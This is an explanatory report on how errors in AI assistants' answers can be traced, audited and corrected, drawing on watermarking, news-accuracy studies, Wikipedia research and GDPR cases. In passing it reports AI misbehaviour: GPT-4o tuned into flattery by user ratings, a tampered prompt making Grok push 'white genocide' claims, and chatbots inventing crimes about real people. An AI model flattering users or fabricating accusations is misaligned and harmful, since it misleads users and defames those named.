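Even a clear watermark does not prove that a model wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own press releases could leave an AI watermark in the text. This is quite likely with a translation, because Claude chooses every word. Light proofreading changes so few words that a detector may find no watermark.

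A missing watermark is even weaker evidence of how a text was written. Anthropic watermarks text from its supported models worldwide, but OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU and lets businesses that use its models through the API choose whether to watermark theirs. An American newspaper can therefore draft its articles with ChatGPT and publish them without a watermark.

Ordinary readers cannot check for the mark. OpenAI lets research and academic institutions apply to use its text detector. Anthropic gives access to a wider group, including media organisations and fact-checkers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. There is some reason to limit access, since anyone with unlimited use of a detector could keep rewording a text until the detector missed it. By 2 February 2027, companies that signed the Code must make their detectors work together so that fact-checkers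 don't have to try each one.

### Signed metadata

A file can carry more information than loose text. Under C2PA, a standard that camera makers and news organisations use, software attaches a note to a file saying, for example, which tool made it and when. The software computes a short fingerprint of the contents and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the contents afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches them.

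The Code calls for metadata with a digital signature and a time stamp. It does not name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits.

PDFs exported from ChatGPT have such notes, but a reader who copies a paragraph into an email copies only the words. Taking a screenshot or converting the file can also lose the note. This is why a watermark alone is enough for free-form text under the Code, which generally calls for at least two kinds of marking.

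### Histories and archives

None of these marks preserves what a text said. Wikipedia saves the old versions of each article on a history page, where readers can compare any two side by side. Each version has its own web address, so someone who objects to a sentence can link to the version she read.

An edit history can be incomplete or misleading. Administrators can hide versions that contain libel or private information, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph is listed as its author. A history is also less useful if the publisher can alter it, as happened with Grokipedia's edit log.

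Libraries keep copies of printed newspapers, which the publisher cannot change. Online, a newspaper can overwrite an article and show readers only the time of the latest update. If it removes the article, as the Telegraph did with one about a family that could not be verified, anyone who wants to study it later needs a saved copy.

Outsiders often rely on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages run by the non-profit Internet Archive. In the newspaper audit, researchers used it to examine a reporter who appeared to have republished older articles with AI-assisted changes. They compared the texts using an archived version from 2021. But the archive contains only pages that a person or program saved, and it cannot access private chats.

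### What a record of an answer would contain

A company that wanted to investigate a complaint about an answer would need to know what went into it as well as what came out. Here is an invented record for a question about a library:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 April 2026, 14:06 UTC |
| Model version | Example-5, build of 18 March 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, web search on |
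| System prompt | Version 212, full text on file |
| Stored memories and earlier messages | None |
| Question | "Is Alderbrook library closing?" |
| Retrieved documents | Saved copies of the council's minutes of 10 March and the library's web page |
| Output | "Yes. In March the council voted to close Alderbrook library on 30 June." Link to the minutes |
| Automated check | Passed: "supported by the minutes" |

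Suppose the minutes record only a vote to ask residents about closing the library. The investigator could see that the source was right, the model misread it and the checker missed the mistake. She would need the saved copy because the council might have changed its website since April. If the minutes themselves were wrong, she would know to contact the council.

The company has to keep a copy of the answer, because running the question again may produce different wording, even with the same settings.

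For a fixed page, the record should also include the reviewer's name and what she checked. According to Freshfields, the Code only requires deployers to identify who holds editorial responsibility and document their review procedures, not to record each review. A newspaper could therefore leave off the AI label without keeping any evidence that someone had read the article.

The Code also treats internal logs of AI output as optional, although its first draft would have required them "where necessary". Storage is not the main obstacle. At half a megabyte per record, an assistant that gives 10 million answers a day would produce five terabytes of records daily, which fits on one large hard drive.

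### What companies publish and keep

ChatGPT users can share a conversation through a link to a copy of it. The copy shows the question and the answer, but not the system prompt or the full text of the pages that the model read. The user who shared it can delete it. In the summer of 2025, thousands of shared conversations, some of them intimate, turned up in Google searches, and OpenAI removed the option that had let search engines list them.

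Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude apps in August 2024, with dates, so that outsiders can look up which instructions applied on a particular day. xAI followed in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. Published prompts may be incomplete; the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic had left out the instructions for tools such as web search. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model writes its own prompt and usually keeps it private.

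Release notes list changes to a service by date, but users cannot always tell which version produced their answer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a record of the name alone would not show whether an answer came from the faulty version.

AI companies keep records that they don't publish, for varying periods. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both generally removed a chat from their systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. Anthropic also introduced a five-year retention period for users who let it train models on their chats. Someone libelled in another person's chat might not find out until after the record had been deleted.

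Keeping everything would also create privacy problems, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments, and the obligation to keep new chats ended that September. Removing names is not enough to protect people. In 2006, the internet company AOL released some 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches.

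Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user or the chat. This protects privacy, but an investigator who finds the mark cannot use it to trace the original conversation. The Code likewise discourages companies from putting private information in signed metadata. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected to an earlier draft of the Code because people disagree about what counts as personal data in metadata, and companies would reach different answers without clearer guidance.

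Much of a useful record need not contain personal data. A company could publish every system prompt and model version with its dates. It could give the user a signed file with the question, the answer and the retrieved pages, then delete its own copy. If the user later complained, the signature would show that she had not altered the text. This would not help a person libelled by the answer unless the user handed over the file. Google could keep a record of its Overviews more easily, since it could archive the summaries for common searches without revealing who had searched.

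A label can show readers that software wrote a text, but not whether the text is true or who is accountable for it. The Alderbrook answer could have a visible label, a watermark and a valid signature and still be wrong about the library. OpenAI says that its own marks neither guarantee accuracy nor establish who is legally responsible.

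## Finding errors after publication

Somebody has to notice an error before a publisher can correct it. The people described or quoted in a newspaper story are usually best placed to notice its errors, since they know their own ages and what they told the reporter.

### People named in newspaper stories

Journalism researchers Scott Maier and Philip Meyer asked people named in local news and feature stories to point out mistakes. Maier says in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that these people found at least one mistake in over 59 per cent of stories from 22 American newspapers. AJR, a journalism magazine, reports 61 per cent, based on 4,800 people and 14 newspapers, for what seems to be the same research. The 61 per cent includes matters of judgment, such as whether a reporter exaggerated. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl say nearly half of the stories contained a factual error.

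American newspapers do not seem unusually careless. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, by Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, repeated the American survey. Sources found factual errors in 60 per cent of Swiss stories and 52 per cent of Italian ones, compared with 48 per cent in the United States. Some of their complaints were probably wrong, because people misremember what they said.

Maier then looked at what ten daily newspapers did about their errors. He sent questionnaires about 3,600 articles, and the roughly 70 per cent of people who replied listed 2,615 factual errors, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories he identified, or just under 2 per cent. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2 per cent of its own.

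Only about one in ten of the people who found an error told the newspaper. They complained about 130 stories, and the newspapers corrected four (3 per cent), so complaining may have made no difference.

Many people who noticed an error had kept quiet because it was trivial. Others thought a correction would do little good, or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. Their pessimism was reasonable, since the Washington Post's ombudsman once discovered a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them years old. Yet most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error, according to surveys that Maier cites.

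Newspapers and broadcasters can find and correct more of their published errors if they try. After the American radio network NPR adopted a stricter corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Its reporters were presumably not making that many more errors, so a short corrections page can be a sign that an outlet is neglecting its mistakes.

Maier's figures are about two decades old. A website is easier to correct than a printed page, but it is also easier to correct secretly. Maier notes that news organisations often delete a faulty online story without explanation, which makes it hard to know whether they now correct a larger share of their errors.

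### How long errors last on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's readers can fix errors themselves. *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) put the median time that vandalism stayed on the English edition at four minutes.

*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) measured how long errors lasted by counting how many times people opened the page before someone repaired it. The study examined 2.1 million cases of damage between September 2002 and October 2006. An edit counted as damage if someone later undid it and marked the change as a repair. Volunteers fixed 42 per cent of cases within about one view, but 11 per cent lasted for more than 100 views, and 1,260 cases lasted for more than 10,000. In October 2006 a reader had about a 1 in 150 chance of opening a damaged page.

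In the worst case, someone deleted the entire text of the Wikipedia article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. The article had many readers because it was Google's top result for the word, but volunteers edited it only about once every 19 days. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edited it. Errors can therefore remain for a long time even on a page with thousands of readers.

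Misinformation, such as a changed date, is harder to spot than a blank page. In one study, three judges examined 308 cases of damage, and a majority saw misinformation in 20 per cent of them. At least one judge suspected it in 126 cases, but all three agreed on only 28. The study didn't count damage that nobody had yet repaired, so a plausible false date could have stayed in an article without affecting the results.

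Hoaxes on Wikipedia show how long errors can last after a first check. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had deleted because their subjects were made up. Volunteers check most new articles within an hour of their creation, and they flagged 90 per cent of the hoaxes within an hour of that check. About 1 per cent lasted for more than a year.

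The longer a hoax survived on Wikipedia, the less likely it was to be caught. One that got through its first day had an even chance of lasting at least another month, and an 18 per cent chance of lasting another year. The volunteers who check new articles look for problems, whereas later visitors mostly want to read about the subject. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years. At least one non-fiction book listed as real Jar'Edo Wens, an Aboriginal god made up in a Wikipedia article.

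Kumar and colleagues also asked people to tell a hoax from a genuine article shown beside it, without searching the web. People chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a program. People tended to trust properly formatted articles, while the program also used mentions of the subject in other articles and the author's other contributions. Language models format almost everything properly, so appearance is an even worse guide to the accuracy of their text.

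Wikipedia has programs that look for bad edits too. One of the busiest, ClueBot NG, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these breakdowns to study how much Wikipedia depended on it, and found that bad edits took almost twice as long to undo. Volunteers and other programs undid fewer edits while ClueBot NG was down, but they were eventually able to clear the backlog because the bad edits were still on public pages, where anyone could find them.

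### An error with one reader

In 2005, Wikipedia's article on the American journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations. The claim stayed up for months until a friend noticed it and told him. If a chatbot had made the same claim to one user, the friend would not have seen it, and Seigenthaler might never have found out.

An error on a public page is also more likely to be reported because more people can notice it. Suppose one reader in ten notices a mistake, and one in 100 of those reports it. Each reader then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the mistake. The chance that at least one person reports it is 63 per cent if 1,000 people read the page, and 95 per cent if 3,000 do. With only one equally attentive reader, a mistake in a private answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being reported.

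Here is what those rates would mean for the imaginary assistant that gives 10 million answers a day:

| Stage | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000,000 |
| Materially wrong answers (2 per cent) | 200,000 |
| Errors that the user notices (one in ten) | 20,000 |
| Errors that the user reports (one in 100 of those) | 200 |

The company would receive 200 reports about 200,000 errors. The people in Maier's surveys were ten times as likely as these chatbot users to report an error they had noticed, but they were reading about themselves and knew their neighbours might see the mistake. A chatbot user who spots a wrong opening time can look up the right one instead of reporting the wrong one.

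The company would also have to find those 200 reports among the mistaken ones. If one in 10,000 users who received a correct answer reported it as wrong, that would add 980 mistaken reports, and only about one report in six would concern a real error. The number of reports would be a poor measure of accuracy. If a new model wrote more persuasively, so that users noticed one error in 20 instead of one in ten, reports of real errors would fall by half even though the assistant made as many mistakes as before.

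### Buttons and forms

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons by their answers. Some services let users who click thumbs-down choose factual error as the reason. A thumbs-down without a reason is weak evidence of an error, because people also use it for answers that are dull, too long or unwelcome.

Companies can train their models on these ratings, but a rating shows what the user thought of an answer, which may have little to do with its accuracy. Someone who is wrong about a medicine may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that repeats the mistake. OpenAI used these ratings as an extra signal in training its overly flattering GPT-4o update, and later acknowledged that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

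The buttons don't help people who never saw the answer. They have to find a separate form or write to the company, as the Munich publisher did. Sites with fixed pages can make this easier. Grokipedia, for example, has a form where readers can suggest changes.

None of the large AI companies appears to publish how many factual errors users report, how many of those reports are correct, or how long the company takes to act on them. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone reads the reports. Newspaper corrections columns are incomplete, but Maier could count the corrections printed in them.

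A company could also look for complaints in users' next messages, which Biswas and Lin studied. This would find more errors than the buttons do, but only those that users notice, and the company would have to analyse private chats.

### The EBU and BBC audit

In an external audit, people independent of the company put questions to its assistant and check the answers themselves, so finding errors does not depend on users noticing them. One of the largest such audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published with the BBC in October 2025.

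Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers. The journalists also rated 353 answers to optional local questions, which the main results exclude.

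The journalists judged whether each answer was accurate, had supporting sources, separated opinion from fact, added no opinions of its own, and gave enough context. They rated a problem as significant if it had a material effect. For example, an inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers, and some problem, however small, in 81 per cent. Sourcing was the most common cause (31 per cent of answers), followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent). The assistants differed mainly in their sourcing:

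| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error, leaving out misquotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had a large effect on the headline figure. Without it, about 34 per cent of answers would have had a significant problem. It made the fewest significant factual errors but did worse than the others when quoting people.

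Many of the errors came from old information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants told some of the broadcasters that he was still Pope, and Copilot did so while giving the date of his death. Copilot also said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Twelve per cent of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation had a significant problem with it. Perplexity appears to have invented statements by a trade union and by Birmingham City Council about a strike by refuse collectors.

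The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, a total that includes the local ones. The EBU suggests that this willingness to answer makes errors more likely and cites similar findings by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites.

The broadcasters have a stake in the result. They lose audiences to these products, and in the same report they ask for more control over how AI companies use their work and for regulators to take an interest. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one company over another, but they still knew they were judging AI. Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own material where possible, which most users would not do. However, the broadcasters did not choose questions to trick the assistants, and they temporarily removed the technical blocks that normally keep some assistants off their websites.

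Another weakness is that nothing is compared with the alternatives people might use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students using a search engine did as well. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI should be compared with existing search tools, which were never neutral or perfectly useful.

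If minor inaccuracies are included, the journalists found factual errors in 48 per cent of the AI answers, the same share that Maier found in American newspaper stories. The comparison is rough and does not show that the two are equally reliable. Newspaper stories are usually longer, which gives reporters more opportunities to make mistakes, and the people named in them know details that an outside journalist could not check. But the result does suggest that almost any source of news would look bad if every small error were counted. The figure for significant errors is more useful, but Maier's surveys have no direct equivalent.

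The BBC had run a smaller test of the same assistants six months earlier, so the EBU could compare the two. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent. Some of this drop may be due to easier questions, because those in the second study had to be chosen further in advance and so covered fewer developing stories. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell only from 31 to 25 per cent. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that smaller drop could be due to chance.

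By the time the EBU published its report, OpenAI had replaced the default model in ChatGPT. The EBU wants AI companies to publish their own results regularly, by language and country. It also released a toolkit with a checklist for good answers to news questions and a detailed list of the errors that assistants make. If later auditors use the same categories, they can at least compare their results.

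### Chatbots and voters

Several audits in 2026 tested chatbots' answers about elections. In May, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also said that 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but this figure is less informative because an accurate answer could fail if the graders disliked one of its sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. The request was reasonable because Anthropic would need to see the errors to correct them.

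Questions about how to vote are easier to grade, because a stated registration deadline is either right or wrong. They are still hard to answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of six models by ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, notes that American voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change between elections.

On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, NPR reported on a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the story, 13.9 per cent of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In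 5.9 per cent, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If each service answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 per cent. In one answer about a congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, so anyone relying on them could have registered too late.

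*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story by NPR, includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This objection is fair in principle, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

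Microsoft's reply suggests that an audit can get a company to act even if the auditor can't force it to. But NPR's story appeared after many registration deadlines had passed. Publishing the first audit results in August would have given the companies time to fix their answers and voters time to check the answers they had received.

Products can also change while auditors are testing them. In the autumn of 2025, States United, an American nonprofit, began collecting answers to voters' questions from ChatGPT and Google's AI. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that around 2 February 2026, Google began showing lists of links instead of written summaries for some questions, especially those about elections. When the researchers asked Google's AI why, its answer included both reducing errors and making search more profitable, though Google itself would be a better source for the reasons.

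### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor expects about 5 per cent of an assistant's answers to be wrong and wants an estimate that will fall within one percentage point of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. The number of answers she needs is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

The 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent requirement, and the 0.01 is the one-point margin. The required sample size is almost the same whether the assistant gives 10 million answers a day or 10 billion. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers, or about 7,300.

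The auditor needs 1,825 answers from each assistant to measure it this precisely, so testing seven would require almost 13,000. The EBU had about 675 for each, which gives a margin of about three percentage points either way at an error rate of 20 per cent. The four assistants' rates of significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, ranged only from 18 to 22 per cent, so their ranking could easily be due to chance.

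The formula also assumes that the auditor picks each question independently and at random from the questions people ask. The EBU put each of its 30 questions to the assistants about 90 times in different languages. The repeated answers give a good idea of how the assistants handled a question about the Pope in June 2025, but 30 questions are a small sample of what people ask about the news. An auditor would learn more from 1,825 different questions than from 30 questions asked 61 times each.

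If grading an answer takes ten minutes, 1,825 answers will take one person almost eight weeks. The auditor would need to grade about 6,700 answers from before a change and another 6,700 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5 to 4 per cent. AI companies often release new models faster than one person could grade that many answers. Software could do most of the grading, and people could check a sample of its results to find out how often it was wrong.

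Outside auditors have to guess what people ask, but the company has the real questions. It could take a random sample of chats from consenting users, remove personal details and let the auditor grade the answers. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, but their questions would probably be more realistic than an auditor's invented ones. The company could also trace each wrong answer in the sample to the person who received it.

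## Correcting an error and telling the people who saw it

A publisher that receives a complaint has to decide whether the complaint is right. If it is, somebody must correct the text and explain the error where readers will see it. People who saw only the earlier version are the hardest to reach, because most of them have no reason to come back.

### How a news agency corrects a story

In its *News Values and Principles*, the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, requires staff who suspect an error to tell a supervising editor as soon as possible, no matter who made it. AP replaces the faulty version of an online story and points out the mistake in an editor's note. The note must use the word "correction", and staff may not write that the new version "clarifies" a factual error. If the mistake dates from an earlier news cycle, AP sends a separate item, called a corrective, and asks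 the newspapers and broadcasters that used the wrong information to run it.

AP can ask them because they are its customers. A newspaper seldom knows who read a particular article, so it relies on a notice on the page and perhaps a corrections column. *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019), from News Co/Lab at Arizona State University, suggests encouraging readers to share corrections and separating serious corrections from minor ones so that readers do not receive too many.

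Correction notices usually give the right information with little or no explanation of how the mistake happened, according to Trusting News, a project that advises American newsrooms. An explanation may not do much for the reader. Psychologists have found that false information often keeps influencing how people reason about an event, even after a clear and credible correction. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested whether explaining where the false information came from helps, and found no evidence in their second experiment that it did. An explanation is more useful to an editor or regulator who wants to know whether the same thing will happen again.

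### What corrections do to belief and trust

In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 people in the United States an imitation Twitter feed. It included a post from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a man who had left Toronto to become an executioner for ISIS. The CBC and the New York Times had both published his story in real life and later retracted it.

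Each participant then saw one of five versions of a second feed, chosen at random. One had no correction. The others had the CBC's retraction, a post by a critic asking why anyone had published such an unreliable source, or both posts in either order. The table shows the effects on two four-point scales, compared with seeing no correction.

| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
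| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic's post | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Critic, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Without a correction, 63 per cent of people thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate. The critic's post reduced this to 53 per cent and the CBC's retraction to 19 per cent. The comparison is slightly biased in the CBC's favour, because the CBC admitted in its post that the reporting was unreliable, while the critic only asked questions.

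The loss of trust was small, but it gives publishers a reason to keep quiet. Even after a critic had spoken up, the CBC lost less trust by saying nothing than by retracting the story. Admitting the mistake before the critic posted did not help either. An AI company has even more to gain from silence, because a critic can rarely point to a public page containing the wrong answer.

The experiment used one story and a broadcaster that few participants knew well, and it did not measure whether the effects lasted. An earlier Swedish experiment by Karlsson and colleagues (2014) tested a minor correction to the reported cost of a water park. According to Freitag and colleagues, the correction did not make readers trust the news more, although people say in surveys that they value outlets that admit mistakes.

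The American Press Institute, which advises news organisations, tells them to see corrections as a good thing and to track each reporter's error rate. Its view that corrections do not destroy trust is roughly right, but experiments give little support to the idea that they increase it. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* describes two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile, in which fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but lowered trust in the news. The effect was strongest when a fact-check contradicted a false claim that suited the reader's politics. Fact-checks usually concern someone else's mistake, so the loss of trust may not come only from admitting fault.

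A retraction can help only the people who see it. If a tenth of the CBC's readers had seen this one, the share of all readers who believed the story would have fallen from 63 to about 59 per cent.

### Six ways to repair an answer

Suppose Ruth Calloway, an invented councillor in Alderbrook, gave evidence at a 2023 trial where one of her colleagues was convicted of fraud, and a local news site confused the two. An assistant now tells people who ask about her that she was convicted of fraud, and she complains to the company that runs it. The company has several ways to change the answer. The times below are rough estimates.

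| Repair | How soon it could work | What else it may break | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source page | Minutes on the site, up to weeks in the assistant | Nothing | Read the page, then ask the assistant |
| Remove the page from retrieval | Minutes or hours | Answers that used the page's accurate information | See whether answers still link to it |
| Block her name | Minutes | All answers about her and her namesakes | Type the name |
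| Change the system prompt | Minutes | Answers on other subjects, if the prompt grows too long | Read the prompt, if it is public |
| Edit the model's weights | Hours or days | Related or even unrelated facts | Ask many differently worded questions |
| Retrain the model | Months | Answers that used to be right | Ask the same questions again |

It is best to get the news site's report corrected first, because every assistant that later reads the page will get the corrected version. But the company can only ask the site to correct it. Other websites may have copied the report, and a search index may hold the old version for a while. The company can stop its own assistant from retrieving the page, but the model may then use a copy or repeat what it learned in training.

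Sometimes no source page exists. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), the answer was an invented story that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story did include his home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

Adding sources can help in such a case. OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks who a person is, and it stopped calling Holmen a murderer, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, the privacy group that took up his case. Noyb objects that the false information may still be in the system. It might also reappear in an answer written without a search.

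### Names that ChatGPT would not write

Calloway's case resembles that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal. ChatGPT generated false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI agreed to filter them out, according to TechSpot. It did this by blocking his name.

In late 2024, users discovered several names that made ChatGPT stop in the middle of an answer. Willison (2024) lists David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of them belonged to people who had complained about false statements. Turley, a law professor, had learned that ChatGPT linked him to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened.

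A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, traces the errors to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before users saw it. The model had not changed. As Willison notes, the filter affected only the ChatGPT apps, so a business using the same model through OpenAI's developer interface could still get the false story.

Such a block would stop the accusation against Calloway, but it would also block answers to constituents who ask how she voted on the library and to anyone asking about a dentist with the same name. Because ChatGPT's filter reacted to a name in any context, a website could also have included a blocked name to stop the chatbot from summarising its pages. ChatGPT could soon write "David Mayer" again, and OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake.

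OpenAI now describes a more selective procedure that can stop certain personal information from appearing in answers. This is better for people who share the person's name, but it is harder to verify. Anyone could see that ChatGPT refused to write "Brian Hood", but readers can't tell when a filter has removed only one accusation.

### Changing the instructions or the model

The company could add a sentence to the system prompt saying that Calloway has no conviction. This is quick, but it would not work for thousands of people. At 30 tokens each, 10,000 corrections would add 300,000 tokens to every request, even unrelated ones. The model might also mention a correction when nobody had asked about it, as Grok did with South Africa after a change to its prompt. If the company publishes its prompts, it would also reveal the names of everyone its model had libelled.

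A better version would keep the corrections in a separate file and add one only when the relevant name appears in the question or the draft answer. The company could do this within a day without changing the rest of the service. The company would have to identify the right Ruth Calloway, and other businesses that use the model would need the file too.

Editing the model itself means changing some of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a well-known method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat part of the model as a table of numbers, *W*, that turns a representation of a name, *k*, into information about that person, *Wk*. To replace this with the corrected information, *v*, a simplified version of the method changes the table to

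*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

The new table gives exactly *v* for Calloway, because *W*′*k* = *v*. But it also changes the result for any other name, *j*, whose representation overlaps with hers, by (*k*ᵀ*j*)/(*k*ᵀ*k*) times the change for Calloway. If this fraction is 0.3 for her sister, the sister's result changes by 30 per cent as much as Calloway's, even though it needed no correction. The full method includes an adjustment to reduce such side effects.

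Edits like these have looked much better in tests than in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that they succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8 per cent in earlier reports. Earlier results were higher mainly because the tests supplied the correct preceding words as the model wrote each answer, so one wrong word could not lead to others. The tests also revealed the answer's length. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in succession, as a busy service might have to, the methods failed badly.

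Researchers have also tried to remove information from models altogether, which might suit Calloway better because she wants the conviction removed, not replaced. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of then storing the weights less precisely, a common way to save memory. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge on average before this compression and 83 per cent after it. A company that tested the full model and then released a compressed one could bring back an error after checking that it was gone.

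Retraining takes longest, and noyb argues that without it Holmen cannot be sure the false output is gone. Retraining would not make him sure either, because a retrained model could invent another crime for him. A company can remove a false report from the training data, but the murder story was probably never there. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a model that invents a fact is producing new information, not repeating a mistake in its data.

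Each new model may also reintroduce an error the company had corrected. The company should therefore keep a list of corrected errors and test each new version for them. Newspapers do not have this problem, because changing their software does not restore a corrected article's old wording.

An outsider can check most of these repairs only by asking repeatedly. If 1 per cent of answers still mentioned the conviction, someone who asked 300 times would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The questions should vary, since a repair that works for "Who is Ruth Calloway?" may fail for "Which Alderbrook councillors have criminal records?" Calloway should also ask other people to try, because her chat history might affect the answers she gets.

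### The right to rectification

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. The nonprofit noyb, founded by the Austrian activist and lawyer Max Schrems (Fortune, 2024), has used the law in two complaints against OpenAI.

The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. A wrong birthday does little harm, but it is a good test case because nobody can dispute the right answer.

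The Austrian regulator tried to get the two sides to settle, then decided that the case was not its sole responsibility. The Irish regulator, which oversees OpenAI because the company's main European office is in Ireland, passed the complaint to one of its units in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a case log, has no later entry and listed the complaint as pending 19 months after filing.

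noyb filed the second complaint, about Holmen, in Norway in March 2025. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. This case also went to Ireland. It was still pending 20 months later, according to noyb. An editor can decide whether to correct a birthday in minutes, so the right to a prompt correction has not meant much here so far.

The regulator may first have to decide whether the law applies. Jansen asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen should have a strong case on that test, because ChatGPT presented the invented murders as fact in reply to a plain question and mixed them with true details about his family.

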